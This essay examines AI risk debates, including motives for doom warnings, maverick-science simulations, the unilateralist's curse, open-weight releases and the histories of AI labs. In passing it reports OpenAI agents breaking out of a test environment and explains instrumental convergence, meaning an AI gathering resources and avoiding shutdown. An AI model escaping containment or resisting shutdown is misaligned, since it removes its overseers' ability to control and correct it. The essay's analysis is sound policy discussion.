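*Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes the suspicion that leading companies stir up public fear in the hope of regulatory capture, with rules too costly for new competitors. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, called the affair a "psy op". The researcher Parker Thayer found that accounts of people who fear AI had spread Coxon's posts in the first minutes. He traced their funding to networks that include Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, both of whom have invested in Anthropic.

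In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published on 6 October, Talking Points Memo founder Josh Marshall finds it bizarre that an industry describes its product as essential, inevitable and quite likely to exterminate everyone within a few years. He observes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere among both those developing AI and those warning about it.

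The social overlap is real, and it weakens the warnings because agreement among a hundred people who learned the same argument from the same few writers is weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements. But it does not show that anyone is lying, since people who believe AI is the most important technology in history have an obvious reason to work on it, whether they hope to build it or to stop it.

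Alexander's reply, published nine days after Marshall's piece, relies mainly on dates. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, debated the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations would cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field. That year he also hired an adviser who suggested a coalition of labs that would work with an international body. Altman likewise wrote in his February 2015 essay *Machine intelligence, part 1*, before OpenAI was founded that December, that an AI might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal.

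These dates rule out the theory that the two men invented the danger to sell products, because they had no such products yet. Some recent warnings may still have commercial motives, since an executive can sincerely fear AI and also prefer the safety law that hurts competitors most. Sincere warnings can also be wrong.

Alexander also claims that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. Grace found in 2023 that researchers in industry and in universities both had median estimates of at least 5%, which broadly supports him. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the gravest risks, but on the narrower question of whether it would lead to explosive growth, academics were more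 sceptical than lab staff. Alexander also describes Hinton as unaffiliated, which was true only after he left Google.

Resignations are better evidence of sincerity than a chief executive's statements. Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars, and Kokotajlo had earlier put his own shares at risk. A marketing campaign would not usually require participants to give up that much money.

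### Whether being early justifies celebration

Yudkowsky and Bostrom took the danger of AI seriously well before most AI professors did. Their example would justify celebrating outsiders in general only if outsiders who defy expert opinion were right often enough to be worth following, and if admiration had helped the good warnings succeed.

Nobody has a full list of confident outsiders, and the ones who were wrong are easy to forget. The engineer Eric Drexler, who founded his own institute to promote nanotechnology, warned in 1986 that tiny self-copying machines might consume all life on Earth. In 2004 he co-wrote a paper explaining that manufacturers would have no need to build such machines. Yudkowsky's early record is also mixed. The researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in 2022 that Yudkowsky had once expected his own small team to build an AI more capable than people, probably around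 2008 or 2010. Established experts have made similar mistakes. Herbert Simon, a professor who later won a Nobel prize, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

People who warn about AI also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known people, ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yudkowsky above 95% and Hinton at 10–20%. Events have supported the early warnings on some points, such as how far AI would advance and how hard it would be to contain. This July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. But events have not yet shown whether Yudkowsky's estimate or Hinton's is closer to the truth.

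MIRI's fame seems to have affected researchers' fears less than one might expect. In Grace's 2016 survey, when Grace notes MIRI was much less famous, the median researcher already put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, the same as in 2023. Researchers' views on priorities changed more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% wanted safety to have higher priority, up from 47% in the 2016 survey, though the two surveys defined safety differently. The share was 70% in 2023, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), so most of the increase came before Hinton and Bengio spoke out.

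*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. This may be because reading the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to read them.

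Coxon's resignation is the best evidence that admiration for defiance can help. One of his posts drew 24 million views, and dozens of members of Congress called for action within days. His walking out was a large part of the story, but the public listened partly because he had spent three years training models at the two companies he criticised, and because better-known researchers supported him. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes one of them, Paul Christiano, warning of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon.

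Turning warnings into research required institutions. MIRI's small staff worked mostly on mathematical theory. Experiments on real AI systems needed computers, students and access to models, which universities and companies had. In 2016 Amodei, Christiano and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which recast the worry as faults that engineers could study, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. Outsiders and their donors did a real service by keeping the subject alive when universities mostly ignored it, but they could not have done most of this work alone.

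### The turn to international control

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would concentrate on persuading governments and the public, because it had come to think technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Time* in March 2023 that countries should enforce a worldwide ban on large training runs, if necessary by bombing data centres that broke it. In November 2025 MIRI researchers published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to cap the size of training runs and track the chips needed for them.

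Some insiders now want governments involved too, though they ask for much less. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. A majority of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

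MIRI's proposed treaty would work only if developers let inspectors in and obeyed limits they disagreed with. A culture that admires engineers for ignoring inspectors would make that harder, even if it once helped MIRI find its first donors.

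## When acting alone helps a group and when it harms it

Philosophers have used simple mathematical models to study when a group gains from members who go their own way. In one simulation of scientific research, mavericks far outperformed everyone else, though partly because of programming errors. In a model of well-meaning people who can each take a risky step alone, the group takes harmful steps much too often. The two results are compatible because mistakes do no harm in the simulation but hurt everyone in the other model.

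### Mavericks on a landscape of research

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represented a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square stands for one approach to the topic, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. Its height represents the importance of the truths a scientist would discover there. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but two hills rise from it, each with a single peak. Simulated scientists start at random places on the flat ground and can't see the hills from a distance. In every round they move according to one of three rules:

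- **Independent workers** ignore everyone else. They keep going if the ground rises, and step back and pick a new direction if it falls. On level ground they occasionally turn at random.
- **Followers** look at the eight neighbouring squares and move to one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own. Otherwise they try an unvisited square.
- **Mavericks** look at the same eight squares but prefer those that nobody has visited. They step back and change direction if the ground falls.

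Weisberg and Muldoon reported these results:

| Rule | Runs in which ten scientists found both peaks | Average time to find both | Share of the hills that 400 scientists explored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent workers | 95% | 6,075 rounds | 24% after 500 rounds |
| Followers | 0% | – | 17% after 1,000 rounds |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 rounds | 90% after 200 rounds |

Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills they explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks were opening paths that the followers could use. But they noted that scientists who avoid what others have done can't borrow their equipment and techniques. If mavericks therefore need more resources, they suggested, the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

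Mavericks in this simulation avoid ground that others have covered, so they have to know what others have published. This rule involves no contempt for universities or regulators. Any benefit comes from combining independence with close attention to other people's work.

### Errors in the program

*Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports that two of the three rules in the code did not work as described. On flat ground, the independent workers stood still 98% of the time. Followers would move to a visited square even if it was only as high as their own, so a lone follower that stepped onto a new square went back to the one it had just left, and shuttled between the two for the rest of the run.

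Correcting the errors changed the ranking. In groups of 100, independent workers explored 67% of the hills within 200 rounds, mavericks 37% and followers 23%. In groups of ten, independent workers found both peaks in every run, while mavericks did so in 75% of runs. Alexander and colleagues also counted the discoveries of mavericks and followers separately and found that the mavericks did not make the followers more productive. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills without mavericks and 21% alongside 50 mavericks.

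*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2018) rebuilt the simulation in another programming language. Stopping followers from moving to squares of equal height made them about ten times as efficient. Mavericks still did best in this version, but independent workers made about as little progress as they had in Weisberg and Muldoon's. Whether mavericks do best therefore depends on small choices in how the rules are written, so the 2009 result is weak evidence about real research.

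Keeping some distance from colleagues may still help. Alexander and colleagues tested a rule that makes scientists steer away from whoever is working nearby. Half the groups of 100 found both peaks within 37 rounds, compared with 41 for independent workers and 54 for mavericks. But Alexander and colleagues doubt that any such result generalizes, because real topics may be far more rugged than two smooth hills, and nobody knows their shape in advance.

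They also point out that if someone visits a peak and wrongly reports that it is worthless, mavericks will avoid it and may miss it for a very long time. Similarly, if an AI company wrongly reports that its model passed a safety test, researchers who only want to do something new won't repeat the test and find the mistake.

### Why explorers might need admiration

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, objected that real scientists rarely repeat published work for no reason, as followers did in the original model, and that they know about more than the approaches right next to their own. In her version, nobody repeats work. "Explorers" look for squares far from what others have done, while "extractors" look for unvisited squares close to the best discoveries so far.

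When scientists could see and move only one square at a time, groups of only explorers did best, at least early on. After 50 rounds they had found 15% of everything worth finding, compared with 8% for groups that were half explorers and half extractors. When scientists could see and move three squares or more, mixed groups did best and groups of only explorers did worst. Explorers seem most useful when other scientists can learn of their discoveries and build on them.

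At a range of ten squares, the extractors in mixed groups were more than four times as productive as the explorers. A scientist who cared only about making important discoveries would not choose to explore, although the group needs some explorers. Thoma suggests that prestige, money or the thrill of novelty may persuade some scientists to explore.

This is the strongest support these simulations give for celebrating mavericks, since admiration could reward people for work that helps others more than it helps them. But a prize for original research would do the same without praising anyone for defying an institution. Thoma also fixed the number of explorers in advance, so her results can't show whether prestige attracts too few or too many.

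All these simulations leave out danger. In Weisberg and Muldoon's version, "research is costless", every scientist can move in every round, and no square can hurt anyone. If one square held the recipe for a deadly virus, a group that explored quickly would probably find it early, and this would count as progress in the simulation.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines decisions that one person can take on behalf of everyone. In one of its examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing this is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. A real example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many other people could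 have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The reasoning goes like this:

1. *N* people can each take the same action, and it happens if even one of them takes it.
2. The action has a true value to the world, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and one person's error has no connection with another's.
3. All of them want what is best for everyone, so each acts if their own estimate is above zero.
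4. Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and call the probability that any one person mistakes it for a good one *p*.
5. Each person holds back with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*.
6. The probability that somebody acts is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For example, let the true value be −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A person then misjudges the action only if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 15.9%. The probability that somebody acts rises quickly with the size of the group:

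| People able to act | Chance that somebody takes the harmful action |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in this model is selfish or reckless, and people underestimate the action's value as often as they overestimate it. But the most optimistic person decides for everyone. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth, even though its average estimate tends to get closer to it. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

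The figures depend on people making mistakes independently. If everyone made the same mistake, the probability would stay at 15.9% however many people there were. Real groups are somewhere in between, since experts read the same papers and talk to each other.

Admiration for defiance could make the problem worse by increasing the number of people willing to act on their own judgement, or by persuading each of them to act on weaker grounds. Suppose praise for boldness led people to take any action they rated above −0.5, rather than above zero. The probability that any given person takes the harmful action would rise from 15.9% to 30.9%, and the probability that at least one of four does would rise from 50% to 77%. The size of this shift is invented, since Bostrom and his co-authors did not study praise.

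### How cautious a person should be

Someone who knows about the curse can correct for it. Their decision makes a difference only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others have probably considered the action and rejected it. This suggests that the person's own estimate of the action's value is too high, so they should act only if the action looks clearly good.

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how good an action should look before someone takes it, assuming that good and bad actions are equally common and that everyone uses the same threshold. If only one person can act, they should do so on any estimate above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 when two people can each act alone, and to 1 when four can.

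This caution prevents few good actions. If four people use a threshold of 1, the probability that at least one of them takes an action worth −1 falls from 50% to about 9%. For an action worth +1, the probability falls only from nearly 100% to 94%, because only one of the four has to recognise that it is a good idea.

Untrained people probably won't make this correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines a 1994 experiment in which people bid for a company whose value only the seller knew. A seller accepts a bid only if the company is worth no more than the bid, so a buyer should take acceptance as evidence of a lower value. In one version, the best bid was 3.00 and a buyer who ignored this evidence would bid 3.56, but people bid even more. In another version, where ignoring it should make buyers bid too little, they did.

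Even perfectly rational people would not escape the curse completely. If everyone stays silent because they assume the others have seen a problem, silence is no longer evidence that anyone has, and each person can reasonably act on their own judgement again. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analysed such reasoning in juries in 1998. Their method gives a stable outcome in which people who think an action is good take it only some of the time.

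Suppose 15 people each have a 75% chance of judging an action correctly, and good and bad actions are equally likely and equally important. Each person who favours the action should take it with a probability of about 15%. Under this rule, somebody takes a harmful action about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own judgement. A majority vote would approve a harmful action less than 2% of the time. The curse is therefore partly a result of naive reasoning, as critics say, but consulting each other helps far more than reasoning well alone.

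Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that people can usually do such calculations, so they also suggest a simple rule, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A researcher can go on believing, and arguing, that everyone else is wrong, but should let the group decide whether to act. The group could obey existing laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone, or it could hold a vote. People who cannot contact each other could choose to act only if they expect most of the others would agree. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else.

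In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they settled on guidelines.

Most of these rules need an institution, or at least a group that can meet and reach a decision, so people who despise all institutions would find the rules harder to use. But Bostrom and his co-authors acknowledge that existing institutions may be biased. They also acknowledge that national laws don't help when countries disagree, because if every country obeys only its own laws, the most optimistic country decides for the world.

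### When anyone can say no

The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one of several bodies can block a project. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him, but one giantess refused, so he stayed dead. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can likewise block a resolution alone. Some vetoes simply serve national interests, but a country can also veto a good resolution because it honestly thinks the resolution would do harm.

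Suppose a project has a true value of +1 and needs approval from ten bodies, each with a 15.9% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. There is an 82% chance that at least one will block it. A system can therefore be far too cautious even if every committee is sensible and unbiased, and adding another committee makes this worse. This supports the complaint that institutions obstruct useful technology, at least where a project needs many separate permissions. It also means that someone who objects to a project alone should not automatically be trusted more than an inventor who acts alone.

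Groups can also correct for this. Reviewers could block a project only when it looks clearly harmful, or a majority could decide. Requiring everyone's agreement makes more sense when a wrong approval would be much worse than a wrong refusal. Buterin's weekly approvals for AI chips, for example, would need all three international bodies to agree. With the same error rate as before, the three would wrongly stop a beneficial use 40% of the time but wrongly allow a harmful one only 0.4% of the time. A wrong refusal might last a week, while the harm from a wrong approval could be permanent. If the three bodies relied on the same advisers, though, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the third signature would add much less protection.

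### What history shows about acting alone

Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support them. Much of what people now regard as progress came from "mavericks, dissidents, and visionaries" whom existing institutions tried to suppress. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed publishing them, so he would have lost a vote among them.

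"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies. People may remember successful rebels and forget the failures. The vote could also include everyone the decision affects, and many people outside the government might have supported Ellsberg. And if scholars were once too deferential for other reasons, some extra recklessness may have brought them closer to the right balance. That deference may have faded now that scientists win prizes for originality, but the curse still applies.

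Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas were more candid about the difficulty in an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). They admitted that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and called this "embarrassing". They also warned that if people are still too deferential, correcting only the opposite bias, toward acting alone, could make matters worse. They saw a danger, too, in conformity helping powerful groups, including bad ones. If the members of a criminal cartel each leave as soon as they have doubts, the cartel falls apart and everyone else is better off. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose employees all defer to the majority would find it easier to carry out a dangerous plan.

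*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that punishment, tribal loyalty and the difficulty of finding a better way already make it hard to act alone, so a general rule in favour of conformity would only slow progress. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Stanislav Petrov.

Semmelweis, Tubman, Schindler and Petrov are good examples of independent judgement, but they don't do much to weaken the case against taking irreversible risks alone. Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands to prevent fatal infections, and a hospital could have stopped the practice if it hadn't worked. Tubman helped people escape from slavery, and Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis. The model applies to people who honestly disagree about what is best for everyone, and neither Tubman nor Schindler had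 that kind of disagreement with their opponents. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, and his decision made an irreversible action less likely.

The post is more persuasive about ordinary research and business, where acting alone usually does little harm. It argues that although sharing weapons technology needs particular caution, people already understand this danger and well-meaning individuals are a minor part of it. Bostrom's paper includes a counterexample from the 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was harming democracy. They knew this might help other countries build one.

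### Searching for ideas and taking irreversible action

The two kinds of model fit together if searching for an idea is a separate step from acting on it. One reader of the LessWrong post summed this up as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A researcher who tries an unpopular theory usually loses only time if it turns out to be wrong, and colleagues can ignore the result, so groups should want many people to do this. When an action affects everyone and nobody can undo it, one person's mistake can harm the whole group, so the group should want several people to agree first.

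Research and action are sometimes hard to separate. An experiment with a dangerous virus is a search for knowledge, but the virus may escape. Publishing a discovery can also be an irreversible act.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) adds that it matters whether anyone will check the work later. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on even if it may have side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong argues that the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies. He placed future AI, but not the AI of 2016, in all three groups.

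This distinction also separates warning about AI from building it. Publishing an argument that AI is dangerous mostly contributes to the search, since readers can reject it, whereas releasing a dangerous system can do irreversible harm. A warning can also do irreversible harm if it includes instructions for misusing a model.

### Releasing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights is one of the clearest examples of the curse in AI. A company can publish the weights of a powerful model it has trained without asking anyone, and other people bear many of the consequences. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits Pause on Its Meta Killer* (2025). OpenAI released the model in August.

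*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that releasing a model's weights openly has clear benefits, including for safety research, but lists four dangers. Users can train the model further on harmful material such as virology papers, remove its safeguards, use it where the developer cannot see them, and make it more capable than it was when the developer tested its safety. The paper concludes that developers should not release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and should never promise in advance to release weights whatever the risks.

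A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can still withdraw access after release. In a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, OpenAI described cutting off hackers who had misused its models. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

Developers can therefore separate testing a model for faults from deciding whether to publish its weights. They can let independent researchers attack a hosted version, or share the weights with a few trusted laboratories, before releasing them to everyone. Publishing the weights should require stronger evidence that release is safe, or agreement from people outside the company. If a founder can overrule everyone, objections from colleagues can't prevent a mistaken release.

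Better tests would also reduce the curse. In the example with four people and an action worth −1, halving the typical error would cut the probability of a harmful decision from 50% to about 9%. This would protect as well as the higher threshold does, without making developers miss more good releases. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that existing tests don't yet give developers enough confidence to decide whether to withhold a model, and that competition discourages them from holding back alone.

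Developers also act for reasons other than the common good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the French company Mistral presents open weights as a way for France to gain control over its own AI. The curse would exist even if every developer cared only about humanity. National ambition and commercial rivalry probably make it worse, and so does having more companies able to train such models.

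Releasing a model's weights does less additional harm if similar weights are already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that the larger of OpenAI's open models scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. A developer could reasonably argue that withholding one more model of that kind would achieve little. The argument doesn't apply to a model that is much more dangerous than anything already public, because the first developer to release one decides for everyone else.

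Requiring several agencies to approve every release would create the opposite problem, since any one of them could block a useful model by mistake. That would delay the benefits of wide access, but the agency could reconsider the following month, whereas nobody can undo a release. Requiring several approvals therefore makes the most sense for models that might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, and the least for models that add little to what anyone can already download.

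## Whether founders who distrusted existing AI labs built safer ones

People who distrusted existing AI labs founded OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In a July 2026 comparison of nine companies' safety practices, Anthropic ranked first with only a C+, OpenAI second and xAI seventh. Founders with similar fears have evidently built companies with very different safety practices. Each new company also gave the existing labs another competitor, and a ranking can't show whether the industry as a whole became safer.

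### OpenAI and the fear of Demis Hassabis

Demis Hassabis, a former video game developer, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people's mental abilities in any subject. Google bought the company in 2014. Musk testified that a conversation with Google's co-founder Larry Page inspired him to start OpenAI. Musk said Page had shrugged at the idea of AI wiping out humanity, Digitpatrox reported. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015.

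Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made many of the founders' private messages public. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes several about Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two years later Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI, told Musk there was little chance of a good future unless someone slowed Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could. Brockman testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at one early dinner was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?"

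These messages express dread but describe nothing Hassabis had done to deserve it. The founders could reasonably have feared Google's lead whatever they thought of him. Stuart Russell told the jury that whichever company developed AGI first "would have a very big advantage", according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. OpenAI would have the same advantage if it developed AGI first.

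In September 2017, Sutskever wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to give the company a structure in which "you could become a dictator if you chose to".

### Musk's demand for control

The founders were then discussing a for-profit arm that could raise more money. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, wanted to control it, and the others objected, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). CTV News reported Altman's testimony that Musk had demanded a huge stake, at one point 90%. KION adds that Musk promised to reduce his control later.

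Altman didn't believe the promise. Quartz (2026) reported that he told the court Musk was generally unwilling to trust other people with important decisions and had made it a rule to join only ventures he controlled. The co-founders also asked Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he died while in charge.

Altman had an obvious interest in making Musk look power-hungry. Musk's lawyer asked Altman about business associates who had called him deceptive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. But Sutskever's email dates from the negotiations and supports Altman's main claim. Sutskever also testified that he had admired Musk as an entrepreneur before finding his push for a controlling stake "aggressive", Fortune (2026) reported.

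Musk left the board in 2018 and stopped funding OpenAI, which created its for-profit arm in 2019. His co-founders had been able to refuse his demand despite his fame, probably because OpenAI needed their skills as well as his money, and because he did not yet have the votes to overrule them.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. OpenAI denied making that promise. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

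The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The trial also didn't test whose AI was safer, and the judge had cautioned the lawyers against a broad debate about AI's harms. OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk's worries about safety grew whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). The same suspicion could apply to any founder who considers a technology too dangerous in others' hands and then builds it.

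### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei has said the group believed that models would keep improving as they got larger, but that size alone would not make them safe. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

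Musk founded xAI in March 2023. That month he signed an open letter asking all labs for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In April he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that existing labs were training AI to be politically correct. He proposed an AI that seeks the truth above all. He guessed, without offering a test, that it would be unlikely to destroy people because it would find them interesting.

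Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. They also planned to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

The unilateralist's curse applies to founding an AI lab, because anyone with enough money and researchers can do it. The people who do may be those who most overestimate how much better they would do than others.

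Someone who distrusts a lab doesn't have to start another. Beth Barnes also left OpenAI, but she founded the organisation that became METR, which scrutinises AI labs rather than competing with them.

### Whether rivals copied the safety practices

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts a safety practice and still succeeds, making it harder for rivals to claim that the practice is impossible or too expensive. He argues that this works much better for a company at the front of the field, which is a reason for a safety-minded lab to build very powerful models.

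Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints an October 2026 exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53. Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including supporting SB 53, applying strict filters against biological weapons and delaying the release of its Mythos model. Calvin's list included that Anthropic had made computing deals worth $500 billion, spent heavily on automating AI research, and dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough.

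Amodei replied that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business and that a safety policy needs flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic had handled some of the other matters badly. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic can be the best available company and still not be good enough.

Both lists describe what Anthropic did, but not what its rivals would have done if it had never existed. Evidence that Anthropic led rivals to adopt safety practices would support Amodei, while evidence that competition from it led them to test less or release models sooner would support his critics.

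The best evidence of copying is the spread of safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December, Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. This order fits Amodei's account. But governments were also asking for such documents, and many companies promised them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

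According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned the most demanding promise in these frameworks, which was to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of the new versions depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes voluntary safety rules as eroding before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

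One of the index's reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The timing only partly supports this. Anthropic dropped its promise in 2026, which may have made later retreats easier to defend. But in April 2025, OpenAI had already given itself room to relax its requirements in response to competitors.

Outside evaluation is spreading too, but it will be hard to credit any one lab for it. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It had already signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A company that hires an auditor this month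 may be following the government rather than Anthropic.

### Whether new labs shortened release schedules

Anthropic had a working version of its Claude chatbot in 2022 but chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The *New York Times* reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk they would accept when releasing AI. OpenAI's founders had wanted a counterweight to Google, but their product made Google hurry. Anthropic's decision to wait did not prevent that rush, and the company released Claude in March 2023.

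OpenAI came under similar pressure. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had given some testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competition, though better automated testing could partly explain the shorter testing time.

These cases are good evidence that competitors affect schedules, but they can't show how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and several Chinese companies already had the necessary researchers and computers, so a race might have started a year or two later anyway. That delay could still have mattered a great deal if safety researchers had used it well.

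The US government caused two of the most visible delays of 2026. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request and released it publicly on 9 July, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

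The best evidence would be dated records of how long each lab tested each model and what its managers changed after a rival's announcement, but the labs mostly keep these records private. So far, rivals seem to have copied the publishing of safety frameworks much more readily than the willingness to stop, and there is clearer evidence that labs hurried releases than that they delayed them because of a competitor's good example.

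### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders had tried to keep any one person from controlling it. A nonprofit board governed the company and owed its duty to the mission rather than to investors. Altman had a seat on the board but no shares, so he had much less formal power than Musk has at SpaceX.

On 17 November 2023, four directors (Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) removed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to both men and to any employees who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. Five days after the removal, Altman had his job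 back, and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

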